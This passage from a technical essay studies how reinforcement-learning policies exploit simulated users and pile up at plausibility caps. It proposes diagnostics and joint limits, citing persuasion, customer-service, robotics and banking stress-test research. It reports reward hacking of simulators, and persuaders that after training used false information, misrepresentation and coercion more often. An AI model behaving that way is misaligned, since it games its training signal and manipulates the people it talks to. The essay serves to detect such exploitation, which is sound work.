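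If the same fraction fades every week, the one-month results in the 2025 study imply a loss of about a fifth a week, while the ten-month result implies only about 4%. The likeliest explanation is that influence fades quickly at first and slowly later, although the studies also used different AI models. A single fade rate is therefore a crude approximation, and the choice of rate makes a large difference to the simulated reader:

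| Sessions of 0.02 each | A fifth fades each week | 4% fades each week |
|---|---|---|
| One a week | levels off near 0.1 | levels off near 0.5 |
| One a day | levels off near 0.64 | reaches 1 in about two months |

The step cap of 0.02 is far too strict as a limit on the immediate effect of one persuasive conversation, but reasonable as a limit on its lasting effect. The measured immediate shift was 12.9 points, or 0.129 on the reader's scale, which is more than six times the cap. Ten months later, 0.019 remained, just under the cap. A designer who chooses 0.02 to limit the lasting effect and then adds fading to the simulator counts the fading twice.

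All these sums assume that every session adds as much as the first. Nobody seems to have established this, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future work whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. In that study, 770 Italians talked to a chatbot about the same topic once a week for four weeks. Their conviction mostly stayed near its starting level, though they reported more change when asked how far the conversation had changed their opinion. This was a mild test, since the platform nudged users to look for mistakes in the chatbot's arguments. But it suggests that a simulator should not treat "my opinion changed" and "my conviction weakened" as the same quantity.

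Other quantities persist for more or less time than political attitudes do. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged news items much more accurately while a chatbot was helping them, but their accuracy without help declined over four weeks of sessions. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) found no significant improvement after one week in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones.

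Two other studies, by contrast, found no fading after two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 people and found the same increase in intellectual humility (willingness to accept that one may be wrong) after 14 days as straight after the conversation. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a persuasive chatbot's influence on moral judgements grew over two weeks, with the index of persuasion rising from 0.087 to 0.158. However, the index for a neutral chatbot also rose, so the gap between them grew only from 0.107 to 0.128, and only about 50 people took part. Two weeks is also too short to rule out the slow decline seen over ten months. Still, a designer would be wrong to give all ten quantities the same fade rate.

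### Rare in the logs, but perhaps reachable

The probabilities above describe people whom nobody was pushing towards all ten caps. A new policy may be able to move readers into states the site's old feed never produced. If so, the corner could be a real vulnerability, and dismissing it as a simulator error would hide the harm that testing is meant to find.

The arithmetic considerably strengthens this objection. Suppose a new policy really does raise all ten quantities by one standard deviation in every reader. If the quantities are independent, the share of readers over all ten caps rises about 14 million-fold, though only to 1 in 720,000. If they have a correlation of 0.5, it rises from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 62. A push that leaves the average reader well below every cap can therefore make readers over all ten caps common enough for the site's staff to notice.

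In one persuasion study, human records were a poor guide to what was possible. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive each of their human persuaders was, including champion debaters. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, while the AI systems averaged 13.9. A designer who had capped persuasion at the best human result would have ruled out the average effect that AI conversations had on real people.

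There is also evidence that optimising against a model of people can work on real people. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's belief. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. The model was effectively a simulated user, and replies selected this way were more persuasive to real people, by 2.32 points for open-source chatbots and about 0.6 for commercial ones. However, picking the best of a dozen or so replies is much weaker optimisation than training a policy for millions of steps, so the chatbot had less opportunity to exploit the model's errors.

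Both results show that a cap based on past behaviour can be too low, which is a good reason not to treat a 95th percentile as a limit on human behaviour. But each result concerns a single quantity, so they don't show that ten quantities can all reach their caps in the same person. The chatbot persona that raised sessions by 30% raised time by under 3%, which is a small piece of evidence that the quantities may not all reach their caps together.

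More logs from the old feed would not show whether the corner is a vulnerability or an error, because readers under that feed would look the same in either case. A model trained on those logs to judge how plausible a user is would have the same limitation. Data from people randomly assigned to a policy optimised to move them could distinguish the two explanations.

Some such data exist. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) measured belief change in 1,035 people who talked to manipulative chatbots, but only immediately afterwards. A better model for the design is *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which randomly assigned 1,400 Americans to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 sessions over three weeks, and the researchers measured some outcomes repeatedly during that time.

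For the news site, a trial would give some readers the old feed and others the optimised policy at a fraction of its full strength, such as a quarter or half. The designer would write down the simulator's predictions beforehand, then measure all ten quantities in each person, because separate averages cannot show whether the same people are high on everything. The designer would measure them again some weeks after the push ended. If real readers' quantities rise together by about the predicted amounts, the designer should treat the corner as a danger to real people. If all ten rise in the simulated reader, but only two or three rise in real readers and the others fall back, the policy is probably exploiting the simulator.

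Counting the people over all ten caps would not work in a trial of that size. Even at a correlation of 0.5, the designer would expect fewer than one among 1,400 readers on the old feed. The sum of the ten values is a more sensitive measure. With 350 people in each group and the same correlation, a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.6 in the average total, a tenth of the way to the corner. The designer would still have to check each quantity separately, since a large rise in one or two could produce the same total.

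A trial at partial strength can show whether the simulator is already wrong after the first few steps toward the corner, but not what happens at the corner itself. Pushing people all the way there to find out would be hard to justify.

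## What experiments with simulated users show, and how to detect saturation

In 2026, several teams tried trained policies on a different simulator or let people use them in an ordinary task, which is much easier to justify than pushing anyone to every plausibility limit at once. Their results are good evidence that policies exploit simulated users, but weak evidence that policies drive several quantities to their caps together, because almost none of the teams counted how many quantities were at their caps.

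### Agents that learn one simulator's habits

*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train customer-service agents, which are language models that look up and change a company's records at a customer's request. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, plays the customer. The agent's reward depends on how close the database ends up to the correct state, so flattering the customer does not increase it. But the agent needs information from the customer, and a simulated customer may reveal more than a real one would.

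To test for this, Zeng and colleagues trained the same starting model under two conditions that differed only in the simulator's temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. The simulated customer's phrasing is predictable at 0.1 and more varied at 1.0. The agent trained at 0.1 earned more reward, and sooner. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer, that agent's score on retail tasks peaked at around 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, although its score with DeepSeek customers stayed high. The agent trained at 1.0 held steady or improved with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the other.

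An agent that keeps improving with one customer while getting worse with another has probably learned about the first customer rather than the job. Zeng and colleagues suspect that it learned phrasings that draw out extra hints, but their evidence is the pattern of scores, and an agent that had seen too little variety might produce the same pattern. GPT-4.1 is also not a person, so results with it don't establish how the agent would do with real customers. The experiment isn't evidence about saturation, because the agent gained nothing by reaching the 50-turn limit on conversations.

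### An improvement that people did not notice

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), Suh, Raj and colleagues trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was an ordinary language model. Another was the same model fine-tuned on what real people had typed in a large collection of chatbot conversations. Then 283 people each worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with two assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at each of at least five turns.

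Participants preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained one 50.6% of the time (95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%), which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the learned user model 58.1% of the time over the untrained one and 57.3% of the time over the one trained with the role-playing model, and the intervals for both results exclude 50%.

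On a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations, scored by language models, moving to a more capable 32-billion-parameter role-player brought no significant gain. Enlarging the learned user model from 14 to 32 billion parameters, however, raised the win rate of the assistant trained with it from 68.4% to 75.0% against the untrained assistant.

This is strong evidence that reward from a simulated user can rise without any benefit to people, and that the simulator is the cause, since the researchers kept the reward rubric, judges and starting assistant the same. It is weaker evidence that the assistant exploited the simulator, because the role-player may have been so cooperative that the assistant had little to learn from it. The assistants were also small, and the participants did only writing tasks.

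### Errors waiting for a policy to find them

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how cooperative simulated customers are. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, and had 31 language-model simulators play the same customers with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose simulators produced a higher success rate than people did, but four models built to imitate people produced lower rates. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to those models' trouble following the task instructions rather than to greater realism.

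The simulated customers were more polite than people and wrote longer messages. About 49% of GPT-4o's turns were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. The simulated customers also gave more positive feedback. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by 55% of the rating scale for the agent's human-likeness and by 18% for its overall quality, though GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter about whether the agent had finished the task.

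Nobody trained the agent on these simulators, so the study measures how much simulator error a policy could exploit, not how much one does exploit. In a small follow-up on 50 tasks, the researchers rewrote one simulator's prompt to correct the differences they had found. Some features moved closer to human values but others moved away, so the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, which matters for anyone who sets limits one quantity at a time.

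Simulated targets of persuasion also have errors of this kind. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compares six persuaders, one of which used only trivial arguments. That persuader ranked first or second when a language model played the target, but last when the paper's own probabilistic model of belief did. A policy trained on the language-model targets could therefore earn reward with arguments that ought to fail.

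In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a simulated listener reports a belief between 0 and 1 after every message, and the persuader's reward is the shift in that belief. After training, persuaders used false information, misrepresentation and coercion much more often. The only natural cap in this setting is that belief cannot exceed 1.

### A walking robot as a measured parallel

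The effects of a policy moving outside its simulator's training data are easier to see in robotics. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026), an independent researcher rebuilt a published simulator for a four-legged robot. The simulator is a neural network that predicts the robot's next state as 45 numbers, such as joint angles and body speed. Singh trained walking policies in this simulator and then ran them in a conventional physics model.

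The network was trained on 10,000 recorded steps of trotting that included no falls. The policies fell in at most 0.2% of episodes in the rebuilt simulators, but in all 80 episodes in the physics model. In the rebuilt simulators, their states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of the original developers' policy. For a policy trained in the developers' released simulator, which did produce some walking, the ratio was 1.9.

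As in the news reader example, the policy exploits the simulator's errors far from the data it was fitted to. The robot's simulator had no data on falls, and a site's logs will include hardly any users near the corner where every plausibility limit is reached at once. Shi and colleagues noticed something similar with shoppers. Their virtual shop matched the real one better when a new search policy resembled the old one, but such a policy offered little improvement.

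However, a large distance could come from one extreme joint speed or from moderate errors in all 45 numbers, so it does not show how the policies got so far away. Singh worked with one robot, one gait and a home-made physics model, and tested nothing on hardware.

The audit also casts doubt on the common practice of judging simulators by how accurately they predict. Singh's 18 fine-tuned copies of the released simulator all predicted the robot's motion better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead, yet 13 produced failing policies. Running the developers' trusted policy inside each simulator better predicted which ones would produce walking policies, although this test may mostly have measured how far each copy had drifted from the original. A news site could do the equivalent by running its existing feed in the simulator and checking that the simulated readers behave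 as the real ones do.

### The nearest thing to a count

The closest published measurement of several limits at once concerns a simulated community rather than simulated users. *Alleviating Community Fear in Disasters via Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Hakke, Boker and colleagues, 2026) models a population during a hurricane with ten quantities, including fear, cooperation and power supply, each ranging from 0 to 1. Three agencies learn how much effort to put into public messages, power repairs and emergency services. They act directly on four of the quantities, which the simulator hard-clips to that range.

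Fear was at a limit in 58.8% of steps, fake news in 35.3%, power supply in 11.8% and emergency services in none. Those figures match 10, 6, 2 and 0 steps of a 17-step run. The four were therefore never all at a limit together, and fear, fake news and power supply coincided in at most two steps. Hakke and colleagues give only separate shares, so fear and fake news could have been at their limits together in anywhere from zero to six steps. Six is plausible because the same public messages reduce both.

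On average, about one of the four quantities was at a limit, which is far from all four being at their limits at once. But this is not a fair test of the argument, because the limits are the ends of a scale rather than caps on plausible human behaviour. Each agency also incurs a penalty that rises with the square of its effort, which tends to produce intermediate actions.

*LOCU* (2026) trains a simulated two-legged robot and counts how many limits are active at once, though these limits apply to the policy's own behaviour rather than to simulated users. There were 18 limits on quantities such as body tilt and energy use, 12 of them looser copies of the other six. By the end of training, an average of 4.9 limits were active at each update, but only 2.8 directions remained once the algorithm had merged limits that pushed in nearly the same direction. An optimised policy therefore need not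 press against every limit at once, and counting near-duplicate limits separately overstates how many it presses against.

### Measuring the share of steps at each cap

The simplest diagnostic is to record how often each quantity is within a tolerance of its cap, which the designer has to choose. With a tolerance of 0.1 standard deviations, a quantity for the news reader counts as saturated at 1.545 or more. If human values follow a bell curve, about 6% of real readers are saturated on any one quantity, so a simulated reader who is at the session cap in 70% of steps is clearly unusual.

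Running a random policy as well as the trained one helps show whether training causes the saturation. If session length is also at its cap in 70% of steps under random recommendations, the cause is mostly the simulator or the cap rather than training.

Under hard clipping, the designer should record each value both before and after it is clipped. The clipped record shows a trust level of 1.645 whether the policy's last push would have taken it to 1.7 or to 6, but in the second case the policy is relying heavily on a region where the simulator isn't credible.

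Lower limits matter too. In one of Singh's simulators, the reward included a penalty whenever the network's several predictions disagreed. The policy learned to end each episode immediately, and imagined episodes shrank from 228 steps to 1, which a designer who watched only upper limits would have missed.

The main weakness of this diagnostic is that it treats each quantity separately. If a policy drives one simulated reader in 16 to every cap at once and leaves the other 15 well below every cap, each quantity is saturated in about 6% of readers, just as in the human logs. Very high shares do show that the quantities saturate together. If each of ten quantities is at its cap in 99% of steps, all ten must be at their caps together in at least 90% of steps. But if each is at its cap in 90% of steps, there may be no step in which all ten are.

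### Counting how many caps are saturated together

To find the overlap, the designer counts the saturated quantities for each simulated reader and for each real reader in the logs. Both counts must cover the same period. A real reader will reach more caps in their busiest week than on an average day, so comparing simulated readers' weeks with real readers' days would produce a false alarm.

The average count is useless for this purpose. With ten quantities and a 6% chance of saturation for each, real readers average 0.6 saturated quantities whatever the correlations. The spread of the counts is what changes, as this table shows for bell-shaped quantities:

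| Quantities saturated together | Real readers, if independent | Real readers, at a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 47% | 29% |
| At least 3 | 2% | 8% |
| At least 5 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 37 |
| At least 8 | 1 in 130 million | 1 in 230 |

Five saturated quantities would be alarming on a site where the quantities are independent, but routine on one where keen readers are keen in every way. The designer therefore needs to compare simulated users with the site's own logs rather than rely on a fixed threshold. With 5,000 logged readers and a correlation of 0.5 between quantities, about 20 readers should have eight or more saturated quantities, which is enough for a rough comparison. If none of the 5,000 does, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,700.

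Near-duplicate caps can inflate the count, so the designer should also list which caps coincide. The count also shows only how common a combination was under the old feed, not whether a new feed could bring real readers to that combination.

Behaviour in conversations often isn't numeric, so there may be nothing to count directly. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to describe how the user behaved in each conversation, covering six aspects such as how they make requests and how they react to answers. An algorithm sorts these descriptions into 500 groups, and the researchers compare how often real and simulated users fall into each group. On a measure where identical distributions score 0, two samples of real users differed by 0.028 on coding tasks, while the best of 24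 simulators differed from real users by 0.246. Because each description combines all six aspects, the method might detect a policy that pushes users into a strange combination, since many simulated users would fall into groups that contain few real ones. It would miss this if the descriptions were too coarse to distinguish an extreme user from a merely keen one.

### Looking for pile-ups just below a cap

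A cap may affect a policy even if most sessions stay well below it. Suppose the reader's session length can exceed its cap at most once in 100 sessions, and varies unpredictably by 0.2 standard deviations. The policy then has to aim about 0.47 standard deviations below the cap. Sessions will cluster around that lower value, so a count of sessions within 0.1 standard deviations of the cap will exclude most of them.

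Tax economists have a method for this problem. When the tax rate jumps at a certain income, some people adjust their earnings or their tax returns to stay under the threshold, so incomes pile up near it. To measure the pile-up, economists sort incomes into narrow bins, fit a smooth curve to the bins well away from the threshold, and extend the curve across the bins near it. They call the excess number of people above the curve bunching.

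The same steps work for a simulated reader. About 1.1% of real readers have a session length between 1.545 and 1.645, so a designer would expect about 45 among 4,000 simulated readers. If there are 900, roughly 855 are there because of the cap. The designer should also search a wider band, since the readers may cluster at lower values.

Economists can fit the curve on both sides of a tax threshold because some people earn more than the threshold. A cap leaves no values above it, so the designer has to fit the curve from one side, which makes it less certain. But the designer can also remove the cap and run everything again, which economists usually cannot do with a tax threshold. Training a policy without the session cap shows directly where the sessions would have gone.

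Bunching at a cap can have causes other than optimisation. Real people often give the top rating, so a cluster of five-star reviews is suspicious only if it is larger than in the human logs. Hard clipping also creates a spike. If the designer clips the human logs at the 95th percentile, 5% of real readers will be exactly at each cap. Like the share of steps at each cap, bunching describes only one quantity at a time.

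### Loosening each cap and training again

A quantity whose values pile up near its cap isn't necessarily one whose cap limits the reward. Retraining with a looser cap tests this directly, by estimating how much the reward rises per unit of loosening.

*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that when a limit on a policy's expected total cost is active at the optimum, every optimal policy has an expected cost exactly equal to the limit. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and allows every policy whose rule stays fixed over time, so a neural network that cannot represent a nearly optimal policy might stay below the limit. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy could also meet it by taking some users far above the limit and keeping others far below. Users would then not cluster at the limit, but loosening it would still reveal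 that it matters.

However, the effects of small changes to a cap are hard to measure. Loosening the news reader's session cap by 0.1 standard deviations raises the best total by only 0.1. If totals from repeated training runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the designer would need about 390 runs with each cap to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Loosening the cap by 0.5 instead reduces this to about 16 runs with each cap. Tracking the capped quantity is often easier than comparing rewards. If the reader's session length rises with the cap from 1.645 to 2.145, the cap was limiting it.

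Testing caps one at a time can also miss their effect. Suppose each article takes about the same time to read, so session length and articles opened rise together, and the policy can't exceed the cap on either. Loosening either cap alone changes nothing, because the other still stops the reader. Both caps therefore seem to have no effect until the designer loosens them together. Ten caps make 45 pairs, so loosening all ten at once is a sensible extra run.

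None of this shows that the resulting reader is implausible. A single cap with a high shadow price may stop a policy from doing something real readers would accept.

### Testing on a simulator the policy has never met

One test for saturation is to train on one simulator, evaluate on another throughout training, and look for the point where the two scores diverge. Zeng and colleagues' switch from DeepSeek to GPT-4.1 is a template for this test. *MIMESIS* (2026) goes further and compares trained agents under nine user models that were not used in training. Agents trained on the paper's own simulator beat those trained on GPT-5.5 under all nine.

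Good results with a new simulator don't guarantee an improvement that people will notice. Suh and colleagues trained an assistant with a role-playing simulator, and its score with that simulator rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With a learned user model that none of the assistants had met in training, it scored 73.0, against 61.1 for the untrained assistant. More than half of the improvement seemed to carry over, but the people in the study noticed none. They did different tasks, which may be part of the reason. The language models that judged the conversations may also have supplied the training reward, in which case the assistant may have learned to produce responses they score highly. A designer should therefore replace the judge along with the simulator.

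Two simulators can also share a flaw. Mehri and colleagues found that most of their 24 simulators behaved much like one another. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), a trained persuader also worked on simulated targets that were not used in its training. This suggests that it had not merely memorised one model's quirks, but a weakness shared by the targets could produce the same result, as the trivial arguments that moved two different language-model targets show.

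A sound policy can also wrongly fail the test. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) examines simulators trained on logged conversations labelled by outcome. In its simplest example, customers buy one item 80% of the time and another 20%, and the old policy showed each equally often. A new policy that always shows the better item should succeed 80% of the time, but the simulator still gives 50%. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that such errors grow with the length of the conversation when the new policy differs from the old.

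To learn about saturation, the designer should switch the caps off in the new simulator and record all ten quantities, not just the score. If only three rise, the increases in the other seven probably depended on quirks of the training simulator. If all ten rise, either the two simulators share an error or real readers might respond that way too.

### An experiment that would settle the question

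KuaiSim would be a reasonable place to test whether policies saturate several caps at once. It simulates viewers of a video app and is based on real viewing logs. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) uses it to train recommenders. The simulated viewer can click, watch for a long time, like, comment, follow or forward, and can also dislike a video or leave. The paper alters the simulator so that session length depends on how the viewer responds to the recommendations. A policy might therefore raise session length as well as the six positive responses, which makes seven quantities in total.

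An experimenter would cap each of the seven quantities at its 95th percentile in the logs. Comments and follows may be so rare that this percentile is zero for a single session. If so, the counts should cover many sessions by the same viewer. The reward would be the sum of the seven quantities, each measured in standard deviations.

Before training a policy, the experimenter would run the simulator on recommendations like those in the logs and check that simulated viewers reach several caps at once about as often as real viewers do. If they don't, the experimenter can't use the simulator to measure what training adds.

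The experiment itself would vary three things:

- the number of capped quantities the reward counts: two, four or all seven;
- the enforcement of the caps: hard clipping, or a rule against exceeding them;
- the learning algorithm: at least two, with different action distributions, because He and colleagues found that the choice of distribution alone can push actions to their limits.

Each combination would need ten or more training runs. One baseline would be random recommendations. Another would be a policy rewarded for only one quantity, to show how many of the other quantities rise even when the policy isn't rewarded for raising them.

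If the argument is right, simulated viewers should reach more caps at once as training continues, and eventually do this far more often than viewers in the logs. This should happen under both algorithms, and when the experimenter loosens the caps, the quantities should rise to the new limits. If training rewards level off while most viewers are at only two or three caps, trade-offs between the quantities matter more than the argument allows. If only one algorithm produces saturation, the learning method is the more likely cause.

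A negative result could also mean that KuaiSim's viewers are too hard to influence. The researchers who modified it noticed that clicks varied little between viewers, so a policy may have little to gain by choosing different videos for different people. Testing the method on the ten-quantity news reader would also be useful, because the right answer there is known. If the method failed to find saturation in that reader, it would be no use on KuaiSim.

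A simpler first check needs no new training. Anyone with saved *EIBench* conversations from before and after training could compare how often the customer's negative emotion and trust both moved by the usual limit of 8 points in the same turn. Two quantities are too few to test the whole argument, but a large increase after training would be the first direct sign of joint saturation in a simulated user.

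## Limits on combinations of behaviour

If such an experiment showed that simulated readers reach all their caps at once, the obvious response would be a joint constraint, which makes the permitted value of one quantity depend on the values of the others. One kind, an ellipsoid, sets a maximum Mahalanobis distance from the average reader. Another, a budget, lets only a few quantities reach their caps at the same time. How well each works depends on how the quantities are correlated.

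### An ellipsoid around the average reader

Readers at the same Mahalanobis distance from the average form the surface of an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere that is longest in the directions in which real readers vary most. The designer chooses a radius k and permits only readers for whom

xᵀ C⁻¹ x ≤ k²

With ten normally distributed quantities, a squared radius of 18.3 takes in 95% of real readers, so k is 4.28.

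Suppose that this ellipsoid replaces the ten caps, and that the policy still maximises the sum of the ten values. A reader whose total is 4.28 standard deviations above the average total must be at a Mahalanobis distance of at least 4.28. The distance is exactly 4.28 only if all ten values are equal, because every pair has the same correlation, r. The permitted reader with the highest total therefore has every quantity at

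x = k √((1 + (n − 1)r) / n)

This gives 1.35 if the quantities are independent, 0.43 if their correlation is −0.1, and 3.17 if it is 0.5.

The ellipsoid is a strict and sensible limit when the quantities compete for time. When they are independent, it lowers each quantity only slightly, from 1.645 to 1.35. At a correlation of 0.5, it allows all of them to reach almost twice the old cap at once, including sessions of 28 minutes, so the designer would want to restore the ten caps as well. But at that correlation, the corner where all ten quantities are at their caps has a squared distance of only 4.9, well inside the ellipsoid, so the policy returns to that corner once the caps are restored. The same happens at any shared correlation above about 0.05.

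At a correlation of 0.5, a reader at the session cap and average in everything else is exactly as far from the average as a reader at all ten caps. With positive correlations, the ellipsoid therefore excludes inconsistent readers, such as one with five high values and five low ones, but still allows readers with high values throughout.

A region holding 95% of people can still permit a total 4.28 standard deviations above average, which only about 1 real reader in 100,000 exceeds. The region has to include people who are unusual in any of many ways, and the policy pushes the simulated user to the region's edge in a single direction. To keep the total below its own 95th percentile, the designer would have to shrink the radius to 1.645, and that ellipsoid would contain only about 1 real reader in 80.

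The weights in the reward also matter more than they did with caps. If the quantities are independent and session length has five times the weight of each of the others, the best reader under the ellipsoid alone has a session length of 3.67 and a value of 0.73 for each of the other nine quantities. Adding the session cap lowers session length to 1.645, but the ellipsoid then allows higher values for the other nine, and the policy raises them to 1.32.

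### A budget for reaching the caps

A budget limits how much of the ten caps a reader can use in total. A quantity uses 1 unit at its cap, half a unit halfway between the average and the cap, and nothing at or below the average. With a budget of three, the highest total is 3 × 1.645, or about 4.9, whatever the correlations. The policy can reach this total with three quantities at their caps and seven at the average, or with all ten at 0.49. If the weights differ, it puts the three most valuable quantities at their caps.

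The budget has to count partial use. A rule that only prevented more than three quantities from being within 0.1 of their caps would achieve almost nothing, because the policy could hold the other seven just outside that range. The total would then be about 15.75, compared with 16.45 when all ten are at their caps.

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim introduced this kind of budget in *The Price of Robustness* (2004), for planners who work with uncertain numbers such as costs. Each number might be wrong by up to a known amount. The planner chooses a budget, Γ, and guards against any Γ of the n numbers taking their worst values together, because guarding against all n at once is usually far too cautious. If the errors are independent and symmetrical, the chance that the plan still violates its constraint is at most e^(−Γ²/2n). With 100 uncertain numbers and a budget of 30, that is about 1.1%.

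That guarantee depends on independence, and a budget for simulated readers has a similar weakness. More than a quarter of real readers would exceed a budget of three, both when the quantities are independent and when their correlation is 0.5. Many of those who exceed it are slightly above average in most things, and the small amounts add up. To fit 95% of real readers, the budget would need to be about 3.6 at a correlation of −0.1, 4.4 at zero and 7.5 at 0.5.

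This table shows the highest total the policy can reach under each limit:

| Limit | Correlation −0.1 | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten caps | 16.45 | 16.45 | 16.45 |
| Ellipsoid holding 95% of readers | 4.3 | 13.5 | 31.7 |
| The same ellipsoid plus ten caps | 4.3 | 13.5 | 16.45 |
| Budget of three plus ten caps | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Budget that 95% of readers meet, plus ten caps | 5.9 | 7.3 | 12.3 |

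A budget fitted to real readers works much better than the ellipsoid when the quantities are independent or positively correlated. About 1 real reader in 95 has a total above 7.3 when the quantities are independent, and 1 in 21 has a total above 12.3 at a correlation of 0.5. The budget is too loose when the quantities are negatively correlated, since only about 1 reader in 500 million would have a total above 5.9. A designer who imposes both limits gets the lower of the two totals at each correlation and still allows at least 90% of real readers.

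### How banks search for plausible disasters

Banks have a closely related problem because the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, requires them to test their portfolios against scenarios that are both plausible and severe. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, define plausibility by Mahalanobis distance and search the ellipsoid of scenarios within a set distance for the one with the lowest expected profit. Training a policy on a simulated reader involves the same kind of search, but for the highest reward, and the designer did not ask for an extreme case.

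The main example is a portfolio of 100 loans worth €10,000 each, some versions of which lend in Swiss francs. With riskier borrowers and franc loans, the bank expects a profit of €16,001. A hand-picked scenario in which the economy shrinks by 3% reduces the expected profit only to €15,950, although such a fall is 5.42 standard deviations from the average in the model. The worst scenario at the same distance produces a loss of €98,101, which is more than the capital that regulators require the bank to hold against the loans.

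The two scenarios are equally plausible by this measure, so someone who tried only the first would have felt safe. The same could happen to a designer who inspects a few simulated readers by hand. Readers at the same distance from the average can give very different rewards, and a good optimiser finds those that give the most.

The size of the region can also change which scenario is worst. For franc loans to safer borrowers, the worst case at a radius of 4 is a rise of 4 standard deviations in the exchange rate, and the bank still makes €13,859. At a radius of 6, the worst case is a fall of 5.74 standard deviations, and the bank loses €135,203. This happens because small falls slightly raise the bank's income, while large ones make borrowers default. A simulated reader with similar thresholds could behave very differently when the designer loosens a joint limit, so training at several radii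 is worthwhile.

Breuer and colleagues also measure how much of the worst loss each factor would cause alone. For franc loans to riskier borrowers at a radius of 4, the exchange rate alone accounts for 65.3% of the loss, and the other factors' separate shares total 0.5%. The remaining third or so arises only when factors move together. Breuer and colleagues prove that the separate shares are guaranteed to add up to 100% only if the factors do not interact. The news reader's reward is a sum with no interactions, so each quantity accounts for a tenth of the reward at the corner. But if the reward multiplied session length by rating, for instance, the shares would fall short of 100%, and a designer would know that caps on single quantities did not address part of the incentive.

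Another result helps when a designer wants to set one quantity by hand. Suppose session length is at its cap and the correlation is 0.5. The most plausible value for each of the other nine quantities is then 0.82, the value expected of real readers with sessions that long. This puts the simulated reader 1.645 from the average. Leaving the other nine at zero looks more cautious but increases the distance to 2.22.

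### Measuring more can weaken the limit

Breuer's *Overcoming dimensional dependence of worst case scenarios and maximum loss* identifies, in finance, a flaw in defining an ellipsoid by the share of people it holds. Adding risk factors increases the maximum loss even if the new factors have nothing to do with the portfolio. In an example from Breuer and colleagues, two risk managers have the same bonds in ten foreign currencies, but one describes interest rates in more detail and so uses 310 factors instead of 150. Both search an ellipsoid that holds 95% of outcomes, but the manager with 310 factors finds a maximum loss 1.4 times as large.

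An ellipsoid has to grow to keep holding 95% of people as more quantities are measured, because each person has more ways to be unusual. Suppose the news site adds ten measurements, such as screen brightness, that are independent of the original ten and that the reward ignores. The squared radius rises from 18.3 to 31.4. The corner where all ten original quantities are at their limits has a squared distance of 27.1 if those quantities are independent. It was outside the old ellipsoid but is inside the new one, so the policy can reach it again.

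Breuer solves this by fixing the radius instead of the share of people, so irrelevant factors no longer affect the worst case. In *Extremely (un)likely*, Mouy, Archer and Selmi use an explicit formula to derive stress scenarios with the same property, so a bank that uses their method does not need to search for them.

This suits a bank better than the designer of a simulator. A bank wants a few severe scenarios and can accept a region that excludes many ordinary days, but a simulated population has to include ordinary people. An ellipsoid with a squared radius of 18.3 would contain only about 43% of real readers once the site measured twenty quantities. A better compromise is probably to calculate the distance only from the quantities the reward counts and to check the others separately.

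### What coupled limits cost to compute

Separate caps are easy to work with because each can be handled alone. Joint limits can be much harder, as research on robust Markov decision processes shows. A Markov decision process is the standard model behind reinforcement learning. In each state, the policy picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state with some probability. In the robust version, the exact probabilities are unknown, and an imagined adversary picks the worst ones for the policy from a permitted set.

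The adversary minimises reward and the news site's policy searches for a reader who maximises it, but reversing the sign of the reward turns one search into the other. A designer can therefore use the adversary's calculation, with the sign reversed, to find the most reward that any permitted simulated reader could give a fixed policy.

Researchers call a permitted set rectangular if the adversary can choose the probabilities in each state independently of the others. Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the calculation can then go state by state. It starts with a guess at the value of every state, finds the worst permitted probabilities for each one, updates the values and repeats. Each round multiplies the error by the discount factor, which is the weight a reward keeps if it comes one step later. At a discount factor of 0.9, the error falls to a tenth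 of its initial size in 22 rounds.

Coupled limits tie states together, for example by requiring that a reader who is easily swayed by political stories also be easily swayed by health stories. Grand-Clément shows that for coupled limits in general, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every such problem in a reasonable time.

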